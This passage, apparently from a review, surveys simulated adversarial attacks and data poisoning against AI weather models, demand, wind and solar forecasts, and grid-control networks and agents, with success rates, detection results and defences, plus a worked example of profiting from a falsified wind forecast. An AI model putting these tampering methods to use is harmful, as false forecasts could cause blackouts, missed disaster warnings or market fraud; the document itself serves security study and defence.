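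Wind and temperature crossed the threshold for a false extreme when the noise rose by about 0.08% on average, and rainfall crossed it below 0.05%. At the full 0.25%, the attack raised wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second over 12 hours, close to hurricane force. It raised temperature by 24.6 °C and rainfall by 221 millimetres in 12 hours. Places further from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but even the most resistant needed less than the 0.25% limit.

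These largest shifts would be the least useful to an attacker, because forecasters would question a forecast that suddenly made a city 25 degrees warmer. An attacker who wanted people to believe the forecast would stop near the threshold, so the 0.08% indicates the danger better than the 24.6 degrees.

The attack also took considerable skill to design. Imgrund and colleagues tried two existing methods under the same limits, one made for image generators and one for robot controllers. Neither produced extreme wind or rain, and only the second produced extreme heat. When the team removed its own refinements, the attack had 56% of its original effect on wind and 18% on rain.

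### Hiding or moving a real one

A missed warning can do more harm than a false one, so Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three historical disasters from GenCast's forecasts. They altered the inputs two and a half days before each event peaked, when the model's normal forecast correctly predicted the event's location and extent.

Cyclone Amphan caused widespread flooding in Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. In the altered forecast, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and weakened before reaching land, leaving the target area dry. The intermediate steps of the forecast looked like a plausible end to a cyclone. Imgrund and colleagues also targeted the eastern part of the 2006 European heat wave, but the extreme heat vanished from neighbouring areas too. The altered forecast was too cold to be believable, with 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in the middle of a heat wave.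 They point out that an attacker could aim for a believable temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

The third case was Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The team lowered the predicted wind at the landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast, and the predicted track moved to that second point. The storm's predicted centre of low pressure also moved, although the attack targeted only wind.

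Three chosen cases show that concealment can work, but not how often it would. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring a success rate for attacks on storm-track forecasts. In their 2026 revision, the target is GraphCast and a separate program that finds cyclones in its forecasts and joins their positions into a track. The attacker has white-box access to GraphCast but only black-box access to the tracking program. The researchers therefore trained an imitation of the tracking program that they could analyse, and used it to work out what to change.

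The researchers tested two points of attack. In the first, the attacker alters the finished forecast before the tracking program reads it. An attack counted as successful if the program's output matched at least half the positions on the attacker's chosen track to within one degree. In three-day forecasts of 285 cyclones, 56% of the chosen tracks met this standard. In forecasts of nine and a half days for ten major cyclones, 75% met a looser standard of two degrees. This attack does not alter GraphCast itself, and the attacker would need access to a weather service's files.

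In the second, the attacker alters only the two starting states, and GraphCast produces the false forecast by itself. For the ten major cyclones, this worked for 65% of the chosen tracks, compared with 4% for the best older method. Ten storms are too few to give a precise rate, but the gap between the methods is large.

The changes to the starting states were also large. A single value could move by up to three standard deviations of its variable. These standard deviations reflect the normal variation of the weather, so the limit allows far larger changes than one based on the error in an analysis. The GraphCast result therefore does not show that an attacker could move a storm to any chosen place with changes as subtle as those in the GenCast experiment.

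The attack's success also depended on how far the false track was from the original. Deng and colleagues tried four false tracks for Hurricane Zeta in 2020. The attack succeeded when the false track was an average of 180 or 240 kilometres from the original. At 480 kilometres, the forecast storm followed the false track at first and then left it. At 755 kilometres, no storm appeared on the false track, but the original storm disappeared from the forecast. Deng and colleagues explain that an attacker who changes only two starting states has limited control over the 38 forecast steps that follow. A separate attempt to erase the storm from the forecast succeeded. For people in the storm's path, a forecast with no storm could be as dangerous as one with the storm in the wrong place.

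Froelich and Engelke also found GraphCast's storm tracks easy to control. They used a version with a quarter-degree grid, finer than the one-degree grid in the two other studies. Their altered storms had unrealistic temperature and wind patterns, which persisted when Froelich and Engelke switched to a version that other researchers had retrained to preserve fine detail. The ordinary model's tendency to blur storms therefore probably does not fully explain these patterns. A forecaster who looked at the storm's structure as well as its track might notice that something was wrong.

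### Changing one place and leaving the rest alone

A false forecast is easier to spot if it changes the predicted weather over a whole continent. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to change the forecast at a chosen place while disturbing it as little as possible elsewhere. Their method separates the input into broad patterns and fine detail, and puts most of the tampering into the detail. They assumed white-box access to two models. One was CLCRN, which they trained to make daily forecasts for North America. The other was a version of Nvidia's FourCastNet adapted to predict one variable at a time on a grid with points about 600 kilometres apart. Both are much simpler than the models weather services run.

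The study measured an attack's success by two errors: the gap between the forecast at the target and the value the attacker wanted, and the change in the forecast everywhere else. In the test on CLCRN, the attacker tried to shift the forecast temperature in one of ten large US cities by 9 to 10 degrees. The table gives the results in the study's standardised units, where smaller is better for the attacker.

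| Method | Error at the target | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.37 | 1.31 |
| Best older method | 0.36 | 2.40 |
| Random noise | 2.22 | 288 |

Random noise failed even though its changes were, on average, more than four times as large as FABLE's. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the changes matters more than their size.

FABLE did not give the attacker precise control in every test. On global temperature, the same older method came closer to the target than FABLE and disturbed the rest of the map less. On rain, FABLE's error was 69.4, no better than the 69.0 from random noise, and the best method's error was 63.0. Rain was the easiest of the three variables to falsify in GenCast, so a weakness in one model does not necessarily carry over to another.

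Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked a full-scale version of FourCastNet, again with white-box access. They altered the starting state so that the next day's forecast would resemble the weather expected four days after that. They judged the result from maps of the remaining differences between the forecast and this target, and did not give a success rate. Changing only the temperatures in the starting state worked about as well as changing all 20 variables. When they confined the changes to part of South America, the forecast there shifted but did not fully match the target. They suggest that the model mixes neighbouring regions as it steps forward in time, which would dilute a local change.

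Arif and colleagues compare their attack with an earlier test by FourCastNet's developers, who added random noise to the starting state and found that the average of the resulting forecasts hardly moved. The calculated changes were smaller than that noise overall. The temperature-only attack came to 56.5% of its size and the South American one to 10.5%. But the noise covered all 20 variables, and the temperature attack changed just one. Within the temperature field alone, the calculated changes were larger than the noise:

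0.565 × √20 ≈ 2.5

The attack altered temperatures about two and a half times as much as the noise did, but averaging many noisy forecasts hides how far each one moved. FABLE's test is better evidence because the researchers tried both random noise and calculated changes on the same model with the same targets.

An attacker could also corrupt the model before anyone uses it. Chichifoi and colleagues studied data poisoning in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. According to Deng and colleagues, the study found that corrupting a small subset of participants could distort temperature forecasts over large regions. The attacker would have to control those participants but would not need to alter live measurements. Most current AI weather models are trained on central archives, so the finding matters more for future cooperation between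 weather services than for the forecasts they issue now.

### Whether the tampering would show

Imgrund and colleagues also tested whether a weather service could recognise a tampered analysis. They assumed that the defender knows the noise in a clean analysis exactly, which no real weather service does, and that this noise never changes and follows a bell curve. Tampering adds a little noise, so the total should be slightly too high. A standard statistical test, the chi-square test for variance, can show whether the excess is more than chance would explain.

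For each target, the researchers calculated how likely the test was to detect the smallest change that would produce a false extreme. The average probability was 3.07% for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. The same test would detect the attack designed for image generators more than 99.9% of the time, because that attack needs much larger changes to have the same effect.

These figures also help to decide between the two meanings of "increase the noise". Among 5 million values, chance alone shifts the measured variance by about 0.06%. Changes of 0.0025 degrees, as in the earlier example, would raise the variance by about a hundredth of that amount, so the test could hardly have distinguished one attack from another. The reported differences between attacks make more sense if the changes were closer to 0.07 degrees, which is still small but almost 30 times as large.

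A more important limitation is that the test measures only the amount of noise, not its pattern. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not strictly respect the physical relations between variables, so checking whether the winds match the pressure might detect more attacks. But they caution that natural errors also break those relations and that extreme weather looks abnormal by definition, and they conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence.

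The cyclone study gives some reason to doubt this. Deng and colleagues built a detector that learns what clean inputs look like and flags any that it cannot reconstruct well. At a setting meant to flag 5% of clean inputs, it caught three of the ten tampered ones, and at 1% it caught none. They then adjusted the detector using nine of the attacks and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each storm. It caught eight of ten at the looser setting but still none at the stricter one. So a defender who has studied an attack can detect it much more often, but only by accepting more false alarms. It is uncertain whether this would work against the smaller changes in the GenCast experiment.

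False alarms were the main problem in the FABLE tests. The best of three detectors caught 95% of the tampered inputs, but about a third of its alarms were false, even though tampered inputs were common in the test. At a weather service, where nearly every input is clean, almost all its alarms would be false.

Forecasters might be able to spot some of the tampering in the cyclone study without a statistical test. They routinely look at maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. In the data for all 285 cyclones, that height never exceeded about 6,030 metres, but in the tampered inputs it reached about 6,460 metres. An error of 430 metres is large for such a map, though Deng and colleagues describe the excess as slight. They suggest that a tighter limit on the changes would remove it, but that would probably also reduce how far the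 attacker could move a storm.

### From the simulation to a working weather service

Each of these attacks on a model's inputs requires a copy of the model. Imgrund and colleagues consider this realistic because developers have published many of the leading models. If developers stopped doing so, an attacker without a copy could try a black-box attack, but these usually take well over 1,000 trials. With a model that runs every 12 hours, the first 1,000 would take 500 days. An attacker could instead collect a service's forecasts and train an imitation of its model, but that would also take a long time, because the attacker cannot choose the inputs.

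A published model may also differ from the version in service. AIGFS, for example, differs from the DeepMind model behind it. Imgrund and colleagues propose calculating an attack on one model and using it against another, but they did not test how much of the effect would remain.

The attacker also has to predict the analysis before it exists. Imgrund and colleagues say this can be done by running the model on earlier analyses, but the procedure they describe starts from the actual state of the atmosphere, so a real attack might lose some accuracy. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since Deng and colleagues needed about nine minutes per storm and target on a single graphics processor.

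New forecasts then replace the false one. GenCast works in 12-hour steps, so a false storm two days away could disappear with the next untampered analysis. Imgrund and colleagues accept that the attacker would have to keep tampering until people had acted on the forecast. They think repeated tampering could even help the attacker, but they tested only a single alteration. In a longer attack, each new pattern would have to produce the same storm in the same place, or the forecast would shift from one run to the next. For Isaias, the National Hurricane Center trusted DeepMind's model partly because its forecasts did not shift in this way.

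The simulations also leave out forecasters, who are another obstacle to an attack. Imgrund and colleagues write that false extremes would trigger early-warning systems in practice, but their experiment ends with the model's output. Before issuing a hurricane warning, forecasters compare that output with other models and with observations of the storm. The researchers respond that forecasters have no reason to look more closely when an attack hides a disaster. This argument is more convincing for a storm that has not formed yet, or for sudden heavy rain, than for a hurricane like Katrina. Satellites and aircraft were already tracking Katrina two and a half days before landfall, and they would still have shown the storm if one model had failed to predict it.

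Arif and colleagues concede that a meteorologist could easily spot their unrestricted attack, so they made the changes smoother. They judged the improvement from their own maps. A better test would be to give working forecasters a mix of real and altered forecasts and ask which ones they would act on.

All of these experiments used models outside any weather service. Deng and colleagues say their cyclone study does not target a specific operational system, and Imgrund and colleagues notified GenCast's developers of their findings. The finer grids and larger ensembles that real services use would not obviously protect them. Froelich and Engelke were able to steer storms on a finer grid. A larger ensemble would not help much if every member started from the same altered analysis, because the attack on GenCast moved the ensemble's median and not just one member.

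The greatest uncertainty is still whether the false pattern could get through assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues argue that the operator of one polar-orbiting satellite could influence the whole map. But the simulated attacker set the winds, pressures and temperatures directly at every point on the grid, while most satellite instruments measure radiation, from which assimilation infers temperature and moisture.

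Imgrund and colleagues consider the attack too difficult for ordinary criminals but promising for a state. They recommend that weather services delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data. Researchers could test the danger directly on a research copy of an assimilation system. They could falsify one satellite's readings, let the system process them with the readings from other sources, and measure how much of the intended pattern reaches the forecast model.

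## Simulated attacks on demand, wind and solar forecasts

A large power plant can take many hours to start, so grid operators decide the day before which ones to run. This decision is called unit commitment. Operators subtract the wind and solar output they expect from the demand they expect, and schedule enough other plants to supply the rest. They also schedule a reserve of plants that run below full output and can increase it within minutes. If the demand forecast is too high, operators pay to run plants nobody needs, and if it is too low, a plant they need may not have started by the time demand peaks.

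Most simulated attacks on energy forecasts falsify the weather data that the forecasts use, because this data often comes from outside companies over the internet and is easier to reach than a meter in a guarded substation. An attacker could alter the data on its way to the utility or, in principle, mislead an AI weather model that produced it.

### From a false temperature to a missing power plant

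Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, attacked forecasts of Swiss national demand, which is usually between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts. They trained three neural networks on hourly demand and on weather data for major Swiss cities from 2015 to 2017. Their simulated attacker could change only the temperatures, by at most 4 °F (2.2 °C), and did not know the networks' internal parameters.

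They tested two attacks that don't require knowing the model's inner workings. In one, the attacker trains an imitation of the model on past data and uses it to calculate how to change the real model's inputs. In the other, the attacker repeatedly submits slightly different inputs to the real model and observes how the forecast changes. The table gives the average error as a share of actual demand.

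| Type of neural network | No attack | Attack using an imitation | Attack using repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward (takes in all past hours together) | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent (takes in the hours in order) | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory (recurrent, but better at retaining older hours) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Even temperature changes of up to 1 °F (about half a degree Celsius) moved the demand forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, at least 5% of demand. A real change that small would hardly alter a whole country's demand that much, so the networks were probably too sensitive to temperature.

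Such an error could leave a grid short of power. In a simplified example, demand will reach 9,000 megawatts, but false temperatures lower the forecast to 8,000. Chen and colleagues set the reserve at 3% of forecast demand, so the operator schedules 8,240 megawatts of generating capacity instead of 9,270 and is 760 megawatts short at the peak. A 3% reserve covers an ordinary error of 1.6%, but not one of 11%, and the reserve itself shrinks because it is calculated from the false forecast.

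On one simulated day, the false forecast led the operator to leave off a 1,500-megawatt plant that it would have started with a correct forecast. Midday demand exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts, and the running plants could not meet it. The operator had to shed load, cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid in balance. Over ten weeks of test data, load shedding occurred on 27% of days when the attacker used an imitation of the model and on 31% when the attacker queried the model itself. On 86 to 90% of days, demand at some point rose faster than the running plants could increase their output.

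Raising the forecast instead of lowering it wasted money. With small temperature changes, the extra cost came mostly from starting plants unnecessarily. With larger changes, the extra cost on some days equalled that of four or five hours of normal operation, which costs about $72,000 an hour.

Both methods of attack need more access than the word "black-box" suggests. Repeated queries work only if an outsider can query the model, which is plausible when a company sells forecasts as an online service but less so for a model inside a control room. The imitation model was trained on exactly the same data as the real one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other data could weaken the attack.

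Their first simulation also left out power lines. A follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added line limits and made a separate forecast for each point of demand. On a 14-bus test network, the plants together could produce more than one and a half times the yearly peak demand, and correct forecasts never led to load shedding. An attacker who falsified the forecast for a single point caused load shedding on more than 40 of 122 test days. An attacker who knew the network's layout and could change temperature data by up to 5 °F at well-chosen points caused it on more than 100. The load shedding happened because the operator had not started enough generating capacity, or because the lines could not carry the power to where it was needed.

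Each point on a 14-bus network accounts for a large share of total demand, so one false forecast has a larger effect there than on a real grid. The follow-up also used a 118-bus network, where false forecasts at a few points led to overloaded lines and load shedding, but it presents only one example day.

### Wind and solar output

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) compared two types of forecast, both reaching eight hours ahead. The first predicts the total output of Germany's onshore wind turbines from maps of forecast wind speed. Its data run from January 2019 to June 2021. The second predicts a single wind farm's output from its recent output and the wind forecast for its site. They trained a separate model of the second type for each of ten Australian farms.

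The attacker had white-box access and could change each wind speed by at most about 0.5 metres per second. The table shows the typical error as a share of the turbines' total capacity.

| Forecast | No attack | Random changes | Calculated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Germany | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |
| Single wind farm | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |

Heinrich and colleagues set the limit at half a metre per second because a real change in wind of that size could never alter the output of a common German turbine by more than 10% of its capacity. Most of the 46% error must therefore come from the neural network. They could also make the German forecast follow patterns they chose in advance, including a zigzag. The single-farm model behaved more like a real farm. In one example, its forecast followed the attacker's pattern closely only after changes to the wind speeds that were about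 20 times larger, and the altered wind speeds then often had a similar shape to the false forecast.

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. The German model uses 42,500 wind speeds for each hour it predicts (five hourly maps of 8,500 points), while the farm model uses only eight for its whole forecast. As with weather models, many tiny changes can add up when an attacker coordinates them. When the researchers trained the German model on attacked data, its error under attack fell to 7.77%, but its error on clean data rose from 5.24% to 6.22%.

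The study does not show how a control room would have responded to the forecast. An error of 46% would amount to more than 20 gigawatts across Germany, and operators would notice it as soon as they compared the forecast with metered output. A smaller error would be more useful to an attacker. Heinrich and colleagues showed that smaller errors are also possible by steering the German forecast into a range chosen in advance.

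*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) reviews earlier studies of attacks on solar and wind forecasts. Tang and colleagues caused large errors in forecasts of solar intensity. Here too, training on attacked data made the forecasts more robust but less accurate. Ruan and colleagues used falsified solar and wind forecasts in optimal power flow calculations and found high economic losses and possible instability on the grid.

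More recent work studies conditions closer to everyday operation. An attacker who tampers with a live feed has to work out each change as the data arrives. *INTARG* (2026) addresses this problem for forecasting models in general. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026) examines how ordinary errors in weather forecasts affect solar forecasts. Those errors are a useful standard for judging an attack, because a grid already has to handle them.

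### Why forecast error is a poor measure of harm

A larger forecast error does not always cost more. Kortmann and Cramer simulated factories that save money by running harder when electricity is cheap. The factories planned each day's production from a neural network's forecast of German wholesale prices. Kortmann and Cramer trained the network on data from 2023 and 2024, leaving out November 2024 for testing. Their white-box attacker falsified the network's inputs, mainly the forecasts of solar and onshore wind output.

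One study compared two attacks on the electricity price forecasts that factories use to decide when to run. The first pushed the forecast as far as possible from its original values, and the second inverted the daily pattern so that cheap hours looked expensive. The first caused errors two to three times as large but cost the factories much less. Suppose electricity costs €40 at noon and €120 at six in the evening. If a false forecast adds €100 to both prices, noon still looks cheaper and the factory runs then. If it swaps them, the factory runs in the evening and pays three times as much.

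The more harmful attack did little damage when the changes were small. Kortmann and Cramer judged from graphs how large a change could be before a person would easily notice it. Below that limit, the factories kept about 90% of their savings. The most flexible factory normally saved 8.3% of its electricity costs, so the attack added less than 1% to its bill. With changes five times larger, its savings disappeared. This result is evidence against small false inputs causing serious financial harm, at least for this kind of customer.

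An attacker may not need to alter a whole weather feed to distort a demand forecast. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates a local network's recovery after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages and use a demand forecast to plan each stage. The simulated attack falsified only a few of the weather values that the forecasting models use. With ten changes, it increased the forecast error two to three times as much as a standard attack did.

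They then tested the resulting plans on a 123-bus network divided into four microgrids, sections that can run on their own local generation. One microgrid recovered fully, but the other three could not meet about 1%, 22% and 81% of their demand. In the worst case, four false weather values were enough to cause the shortfall.

That worst case resulted from a forecast error of only 0.8%. The stage that failed was planned for 2,822 kilowatts of demand, but actual demand was 2,844, and the local generators could not raise their output fast enough to cover the difference. The error was about half the ordinary error in the Swiss forecasts, and local demand is usually harder to predict than national demand, so a plan this tight could easily fail without an attack. Chao and colleagues assumed that the untampered forecast was accurate, and they recommend keeping more flexible generation in reserve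 for the later stages.

### Corrupting the records instead

*Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) found much less research on poisoning in power grids than on changes to live inputs, because researchers usually assume that training is secure. In one study it reviews, Liang and colleagues altered data on past demand, past temperatures or both, and all three versions of the attack distorted the forecast even with detectors in place.

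This weakness is not specific to neural networks, so avoiding AI would not by itself protect a utility from poisoned records. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates poisoning of a standard linear regression, a much older statistical method. Raising some of the past demand figures makes the model overestimate demand, which wastes money. Lowering them is meant to cause blackouts.

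### What absorbs a bad forecast

In both Swiss simulations, the operator had a single set of forecasts, chose the plants a day ahead and could then use only those plants. Operators in real control rooms have more ways to recover.

Real grids may have larger reserves than the simulated ones. The 3% reserve in the first simulation comes to less than 300 megawatts, but one of the plants in it produces 1,500. The N-1 rule would require the operator to have access to about 1,500 megawatts of backup for that plant, either its own or its neighbours'. That would be enough to cover the 760-megawatt shortfall in the earlier example, but covering it would use up about half the backup and leave too little if the plant then failed.

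Operators also update their forecasts during the day. If demand is well above the forecast at breakfast, they can see this from the meter readings even if the temperature data are false. They may still have time to start fast gas turbines or hydroelectric plants, of which Switzerland has many. To hide the problem until the evening, an attacker would have to falsify the demand readings as well.

Buying forecasts from several suppliers can expose an error before the day begins. Suppose two suppliers predict 9,000 and 9,100 megawatts and a third, using falsified temperatures, predicts 8,000. The average is 8,700, but the median is 9,000, and the disagreement gives staff a reason to investigate. This protection fails if all three suppliers get their temperatures from the same weather service.

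Experienced operators can overrule a forecast, as one did at Hydro-Québec during the 2024 heatwave. They may not suspect a temperature that is wrong by two degrees, but they might question a demand forecast 10% lower than on similar recent days.

The Swiss results are therefore better read as a warning about relying on one forecast than as an estimate of how often an attack would cut off customers' power. These safeguards are weakest when unexpected heat or cold arrives while slow-starting power plants are off, fast-starting ones are already running and neighbouring countries have no spare electricity.

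### Profit without an outage

An attacker can make money without causing a shortage. In a day-ahead electricity market, buyers and sellers agree on prices for each period of the following day. The price is roughly the running cost of the most expensive plant needed, so it depends heavily on how much wind and solar power people expect.

Suppose demand will be 60 gigawatts and wind will supply 20. Other plants have to supply the remaining 40, and the most expensive of them sets the price at €70 per megawatt-hour. If a falsified forecast lowers the expected wind to 15 gigawatts, other plants have to supply 45, and the day-ahead price rises to €95. A trader who knows the forecast is false sells 10,000 megawatt-hours at that price. When the extra wind arrives the next day, the price for immediate delivery falls to, say, €60, and the trader buys back the same amount for a profit of €350,000. Nobody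 loses power, but everyone who bought at the day-ahead price paid too much.

Heinrich and colleagues raise the possibility of such manipulation but do not simulate it. Kortmann and Cramer cite earlier studies in which false data changed local electricity prices. In their own experiment, the attack misleads a buyer about prices but does not change the market price. To change the market price, an attacker would have to mislead enough traders and wind farm owners at once, many of whom have their own forecasts.

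Reserves and updated forecasts offer little protection against this kind of fraud, because the day-ahead market closes before the forecast error becomes visible. The error could also be small enough to pass for an ordinary mistake. But the trader would have to place large bets in the right direction beforehand, and market regulators could examine the record of those trades.

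## Simulated attacks on AI that chooses or checks grid actions

A false demand forecast can leave a grid short of power, but the program that uses it to set power plants' output still enforces the limits on lines and plants. Researchers are developing AI that would be more directly involved in running the grid: neural networks that calculate the plants' output, agents that switch lines, classifiers that judge whether the grid could survive a fault, and language models that advise control room staff. Most of this AI is still in research or trials, and attacks on it have been simulated, usually on networks far smaller than a real grid.

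### Neural networks in place of optimal power flow

A conventional program searches step by step for the cheapest permitted dispatch, and starts a new search whenever demand changes. A neural network trained on cases that such a program has solved can estimate each power plant's output directly from the demand at each bus. It does this almost instantly, but the estimated dispatch may fall short of demand or overload a line even when it looks much like past solutions.

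*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) compared how data poisoning affected three designs that try to keep a neural network's dispatch within limits. The penalty design trains the network to avoid breaking limits by penalising it whenever it does, but nothing corrects its answers afterwards. DC3 has the network choose part of the dispatch, calculates the rest from the rule that supply must equal demand, and then moves the result towards the permitted range in ten small steps. In LOOP-LC, the network picks a point inside a standard box, and a fixed formula converts any such point into a dispatch that keeps every limit.

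The made-up town with two lines shows why such a formula helps. The town uses 300 megawatts and may import at most 200 of them at $20 each, while its own plant generates power at $60 a megawatt. Suppose the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, the formula multiplies it by 200 to get the imports, and the plant supplies the rest. A well-trained network outputs 1, and power costs $10,000 an hour. If poisoned training makes it output 0.5, the town imports only 100 megawatts and pays $14,000, but supply still matches demand and the lines keep their safety margin.

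Agah and colleagues simulated the attack using 200 solved cases of a 200-bus test grid, with the simplified DC model. The attacker had white-box knowledge of the training data and a rough idea of the neural network's design. The attack altered the demand figures in the training records so that the neural network would schedule more generation than necessary. It could alter any record, changing each demand figure by up to 75% of its value, and the researchers made it strong enough for the figures to reach that limit.

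The table shows average results, with the cost error given as a share of the lowest possible cost. The last two columns give the distance to the nearest permitted dispatch, in the study's own units.

| Design | Cost error, clean data | Cost error, poisoned data | Limits broken, clean data | Limits broken, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
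| LOOP-LC | 3.8% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

A grid could not run a dispatch that fails to balance supply and demand, so the errors of 220% and 277% are better read as a sign of how far off the answers were than as an actual financial cost.

These results favour building the limits into the calculation over training a network to respect them. The poisoned records undid the penalty network's training to respect the limits. DC3's correction steps could not bring answers back within the limits when they started so far outside. LOOP-LC's answers stayed within the limits because poisoning changes what the network learns but not the formula. The study did not include a network trained purely to imitate past solutions, so its results don't show whether using a penalty is better than using none.

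LOOP-LC took about 0.07 seconds per answer, roughly 400 times longer than the penalty design, but that is still quick for a control room. Its formula enforces only the limits that its designers wrote into it, and only for the demand figures it receives. If the live meter readings are false, the dispatch it returns will meet those limits for the false demand but may not meet them for the real demand.

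A 75% change to demand records is large, and an engineer who compared the records with metered demand, or solved a few cases again, would probably notice it. Agah and colleagues considered it difficult to detect because most of the values in their data were very small. If nobody notices the change, the poisoned network keeps giving bad answers until someone retrains it, whereas a false live reading spoils only one decision.

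A conventional program can check a proposed dispatch much faster than it can find the cheapest one, so checking the AI's choice this way is a simple safeguard. The safeguard is weaker if a neural network also does the checking. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) examined a network that does the checking calculation under the fuller AC model, predicting the voltages and flows that would result from given plant settings and customer demand.

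Parker searched for the inputs on a 14-bus network that made the prediction most wrong. The worst error in voltage was 0.08 per unit, or 8% of the normal value. Grids commonly keep voltage within about 5% of normal, so this error could hide a real violation. The worst error in reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage but does no useful work, was 3.7 per unit. On the scale usually used for this network, that is about five times the reactive power all its customers draw. In some cases, changing the voltage at one bus by 0.04 per unit was enough to turn an ordinary training example into a misleading one.

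This search uses the network's own equations, so an attacker would need white-box access. A developer could run the same search before deploying the model. The search found errors in a calculation, and nothing in the experiment acted on them.

### Agents that switch lines and set output

A reinforcement-learning agent receives measurements such as voltages, line loads and battery charge, and chooses an action. It might take a line out of service, change the connections inside a substation to reroute power, or set a battery's output. The action changes the grid, and the agent chooses its next action from new measurements. A misled agent can therefore leave the grid in a worse state with each step.

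Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, studied how little an attacker would need to know. The simulated attacker had no model of the grid and no access to the agent's internal parameters, but could query the agent repeatedly, as in one of the attacks on Swiss demand forecasts. In the voltage tests, the attacker could change the measurements by a total of at most 5% on the scale the agent uses for its inputs, and needed no more than half a second per step to find the change.

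The voltage tests used agents that set generators and batteries to keep voltages and line loads within limits. The agents lost points for wasted energy, overloaded lines and voltages outside the limits, so scores closer to zero are better. The table gives average scores on a 39-bus network. PPO and A2C are standard ways of training an agent. The conventional controller calculates its actions from a simplified model of the grid.

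| Controller | No attack | Random changes | Calculated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Learned (PPO) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Learned (A2C) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

The PPO agent seemed to perform better under random changes, but this may be chance, because the averages come from 200 tests with very uneven results. The losses under calculated changes are too large to dismiss as chance, and they were far larger for both learned agents than for the conventional controller.

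Scores do not show what happened to the grid. In one example on a 6-bus network, false readings led the PPO agent to charge a battery during peak demand. The extra flow overloaded a line for more than 8 hours out of 24.

Chen and colleagues also attacked an agent in the Learning to Run a Power Network competition. In this competition, started by the French grid operator RTE, an agent has to keep a simulated grid running for as long as possible while demand changes. The agent lasted 17.9 steps on average without an attack, 14.4 with random changes and 4.9 with calculated ones. If a step is five minutes, as is usual in this simulator, the calculated changes cut the time to failure from about an hour and a half to 24 minutes.

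This result is less dramatic than it looks, because no operator would use an agent that fails within 90 minutes when nobody is attacking it. Run lengths also varied widely (the standard deviation without an attack was 138 steps), so a few long runs must account for much of the average. The test shows that false readings can make a bad agent worse, but it provides little evidence about how they would affect a good one.

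Good agents have been hard to build. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a 14-bus version of the simulator with episodes of 8,064 steps, or four weeks, and an optional opponent that disconnects lines at random. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives results for one type of agent on that grid, with an opponent and under twelve settings. None completed an episode, and all survived less than 5% of the steps, which would be about a day and a half. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, concluded that reinforcement learning alone is not enough and that an agent also needs some rules from grid engineering.

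Zetto and colleagues also found that agents perform better when their only input is the loads on the lines. This restriction might also make them harder to mislead, since in the attacks on wind forecasts, the model with far more inputs was much easier to steer. But the effect on attacks is a guess, because the study aimed to improve ordinary performance.

In this research, an "adversary" often attacks the grid and leaves the agent's data alone. According to a 2024 review by Agah and colleagues, Pan and colleagues trained an adversary that disconnected lines in the competition's grid and learned which losses did the most damage. They set it against agents that had won the competition, and practising against it made a winning agent more resilient. This tests how well an agent handles outages, which storms can also cause, but not whether it can recognise a false reading.

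*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) tested false inputs again, on a 123-bus local network with 20 solar installations. It used two standard methods to calculate the changes to the inputs, one that works in a single step and one that refines the changes over several. The single-step method lowered the agent's average score more, but the refined method caused substantially more voltage violations. An attack that looks worse on the researchers' main measure may therefore do less harm, as with forecast errors and electricity bills.

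A control room could limit the damage by simulating each proposed action and rejecting any that would overload a line. This should work fairly well against small changes to the readings. Readings that are wrong by 5% still give a roughly correct picture of the grid, and a simulation based on them would usually show that charging a battery at the peak is a bad idea. The check would fail when a line is already near its limit, or when the errors in the readings are large enough to hide the overload.

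### Classifiers that judge whether the grid is stable

A short circuit can push power plants out of step with one another within seconds, causing them to disconnect. Engineers simulate the seconds after such a fault to find out whether the grid would remain stable, but there are too many possible faults to simulate them all every few minutes. A classifier trained on these simulations uses the present voltages, power flows and plant outputs to predict whether the grid would remain stable after a given fault.

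This use of machine learning is older than the others and somewhat closer to practice. Zhang and colleagues describe two examples. The European project iTesla built a toolbox of this kind for the continent's transmission grid, and researchers validated another application on the Entergy system in New Orleans. Both used decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions.

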